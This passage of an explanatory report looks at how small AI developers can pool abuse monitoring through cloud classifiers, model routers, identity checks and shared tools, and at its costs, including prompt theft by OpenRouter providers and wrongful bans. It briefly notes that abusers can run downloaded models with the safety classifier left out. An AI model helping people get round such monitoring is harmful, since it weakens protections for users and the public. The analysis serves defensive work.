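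Microsoft scores its cloud customers on how often classifiers flag their traffic, how serious the content is and whether the abuse looks deliberate, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. It stores each customer's text for human review separately. Neither company's documentation describes comparing one customer's prompts with another's. A small app on these platforms benefits from a large company's classifiers and reviewers, but perhaps not from that company's traffic volume.

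Model routers can link one person's use of several models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that when an app supplies an identifier for a user, the router passes it to whichever company serves the request, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If two of these companies exchanged tips about an abuser, they could check whether they had received the same identifier.

Other routers do less to connect accounts. OpenRouter screens all requests for child sexual abuse material. It also sorts a small sample of prompts by category, but by default it stores the results without connecting them to accounts. DuckDuckGo removes IP addresses and other personal metadata from its users' chats, so every request appears to come from DuckDuckGo.

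Identity firms can help developers detect abuse at sign-up. The identity company Okta found people selling cheap access to Claude through pools of accounts opened for free cloud credits, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). The article also describes abusers who use disposable email domains to create false identities in bulk and get free AI trials. One app might get only a few of these sign-ups, but a firm that checks identities for hundreds of apps could notice the same domain or document across many of them.

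Shared software doesn't come with staff, but small developers can use contractors. Coop lets a company give outside moderators their own level of access, so a small developer could hire someone for a few hours a week. The bank's threat intelligence team described earlier cost €1 million to €1.5 million a year. If 20 small developers split the cost of such a team evenly, each would pay €50,000 to €75,000 a year, which is still a lot for a company with ten employees.

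### What pooling costs

Every company that handles a prompt is another place where it can leak. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts through OpenRouter, each containing a unique link or fake credential. Any use of either would prove that someone had read the prompt. People used some of them, including ones planted in requests marked for zero data retention, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

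OpenRouter said its own systems were not breached. It removed three companies that hosted models for it and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, although Network Security Magazine reported that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. All three companies published explanations of data exposures. Together AI blamed a leaked credential and Phala a compromised server. Novita had mistakenly sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, which the users had not chosen, for more than five months.

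Relying on a larger company's monitoring also gives that company power over the small developer, which could lose its whole product if nobody reads a warning. AWS may suspend a customer who doesn't answer its emails about suspected abuse. OpenAI warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, then cuts off its access to GPT-5 if they continue, usually after seven days.

Open tools reduce this dependence because each company runs its own copy. Coop began as a hosted product called Cove. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so other organisations could run it themselves.

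Price matters most for checks that a company applies to every user. Suppose an identity check costs $1. A service with 200 sign-ups a day would pay $73,000 a year to check them all, or $3,650 to check only the most suspicious 5%. The cheaper option works only if the service can already tell which sign-ups are suspicious.

Like a shared list, a pooled service can spread a mistake to many companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000, or about 11%. The reversals were only 0.4% of the 11.4 million accounts it banned, but most banned users did not appeal, so the true error rate could be higher. A user whom Anthropic wrongly bans can still use ChatGPT, but if an identity firm wrongly flags someone, every app that automatically follows the firm's flags would reject that person.

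### Models outside any service

Pooled monitoring is weaker for open-weight models. AWS's retention rules for OpenAI models don't cover the open-weight gpt-oss models it hosts. A small company that hosts open-weight models can install Osprey and gpt-oss-safeguard to monitor its own customers, and can buy payment and identity checks.

None of this applies when abusers run a downloaded model on machines they control, where they can leave out the safety classifier. If they rent the machines, the rental company can check their payment card and identity but normally doesn't read their prompts. Detection then depends on companies that encounter the results, such as a social network where propaganda appears or a bank that handles a victim's payment.
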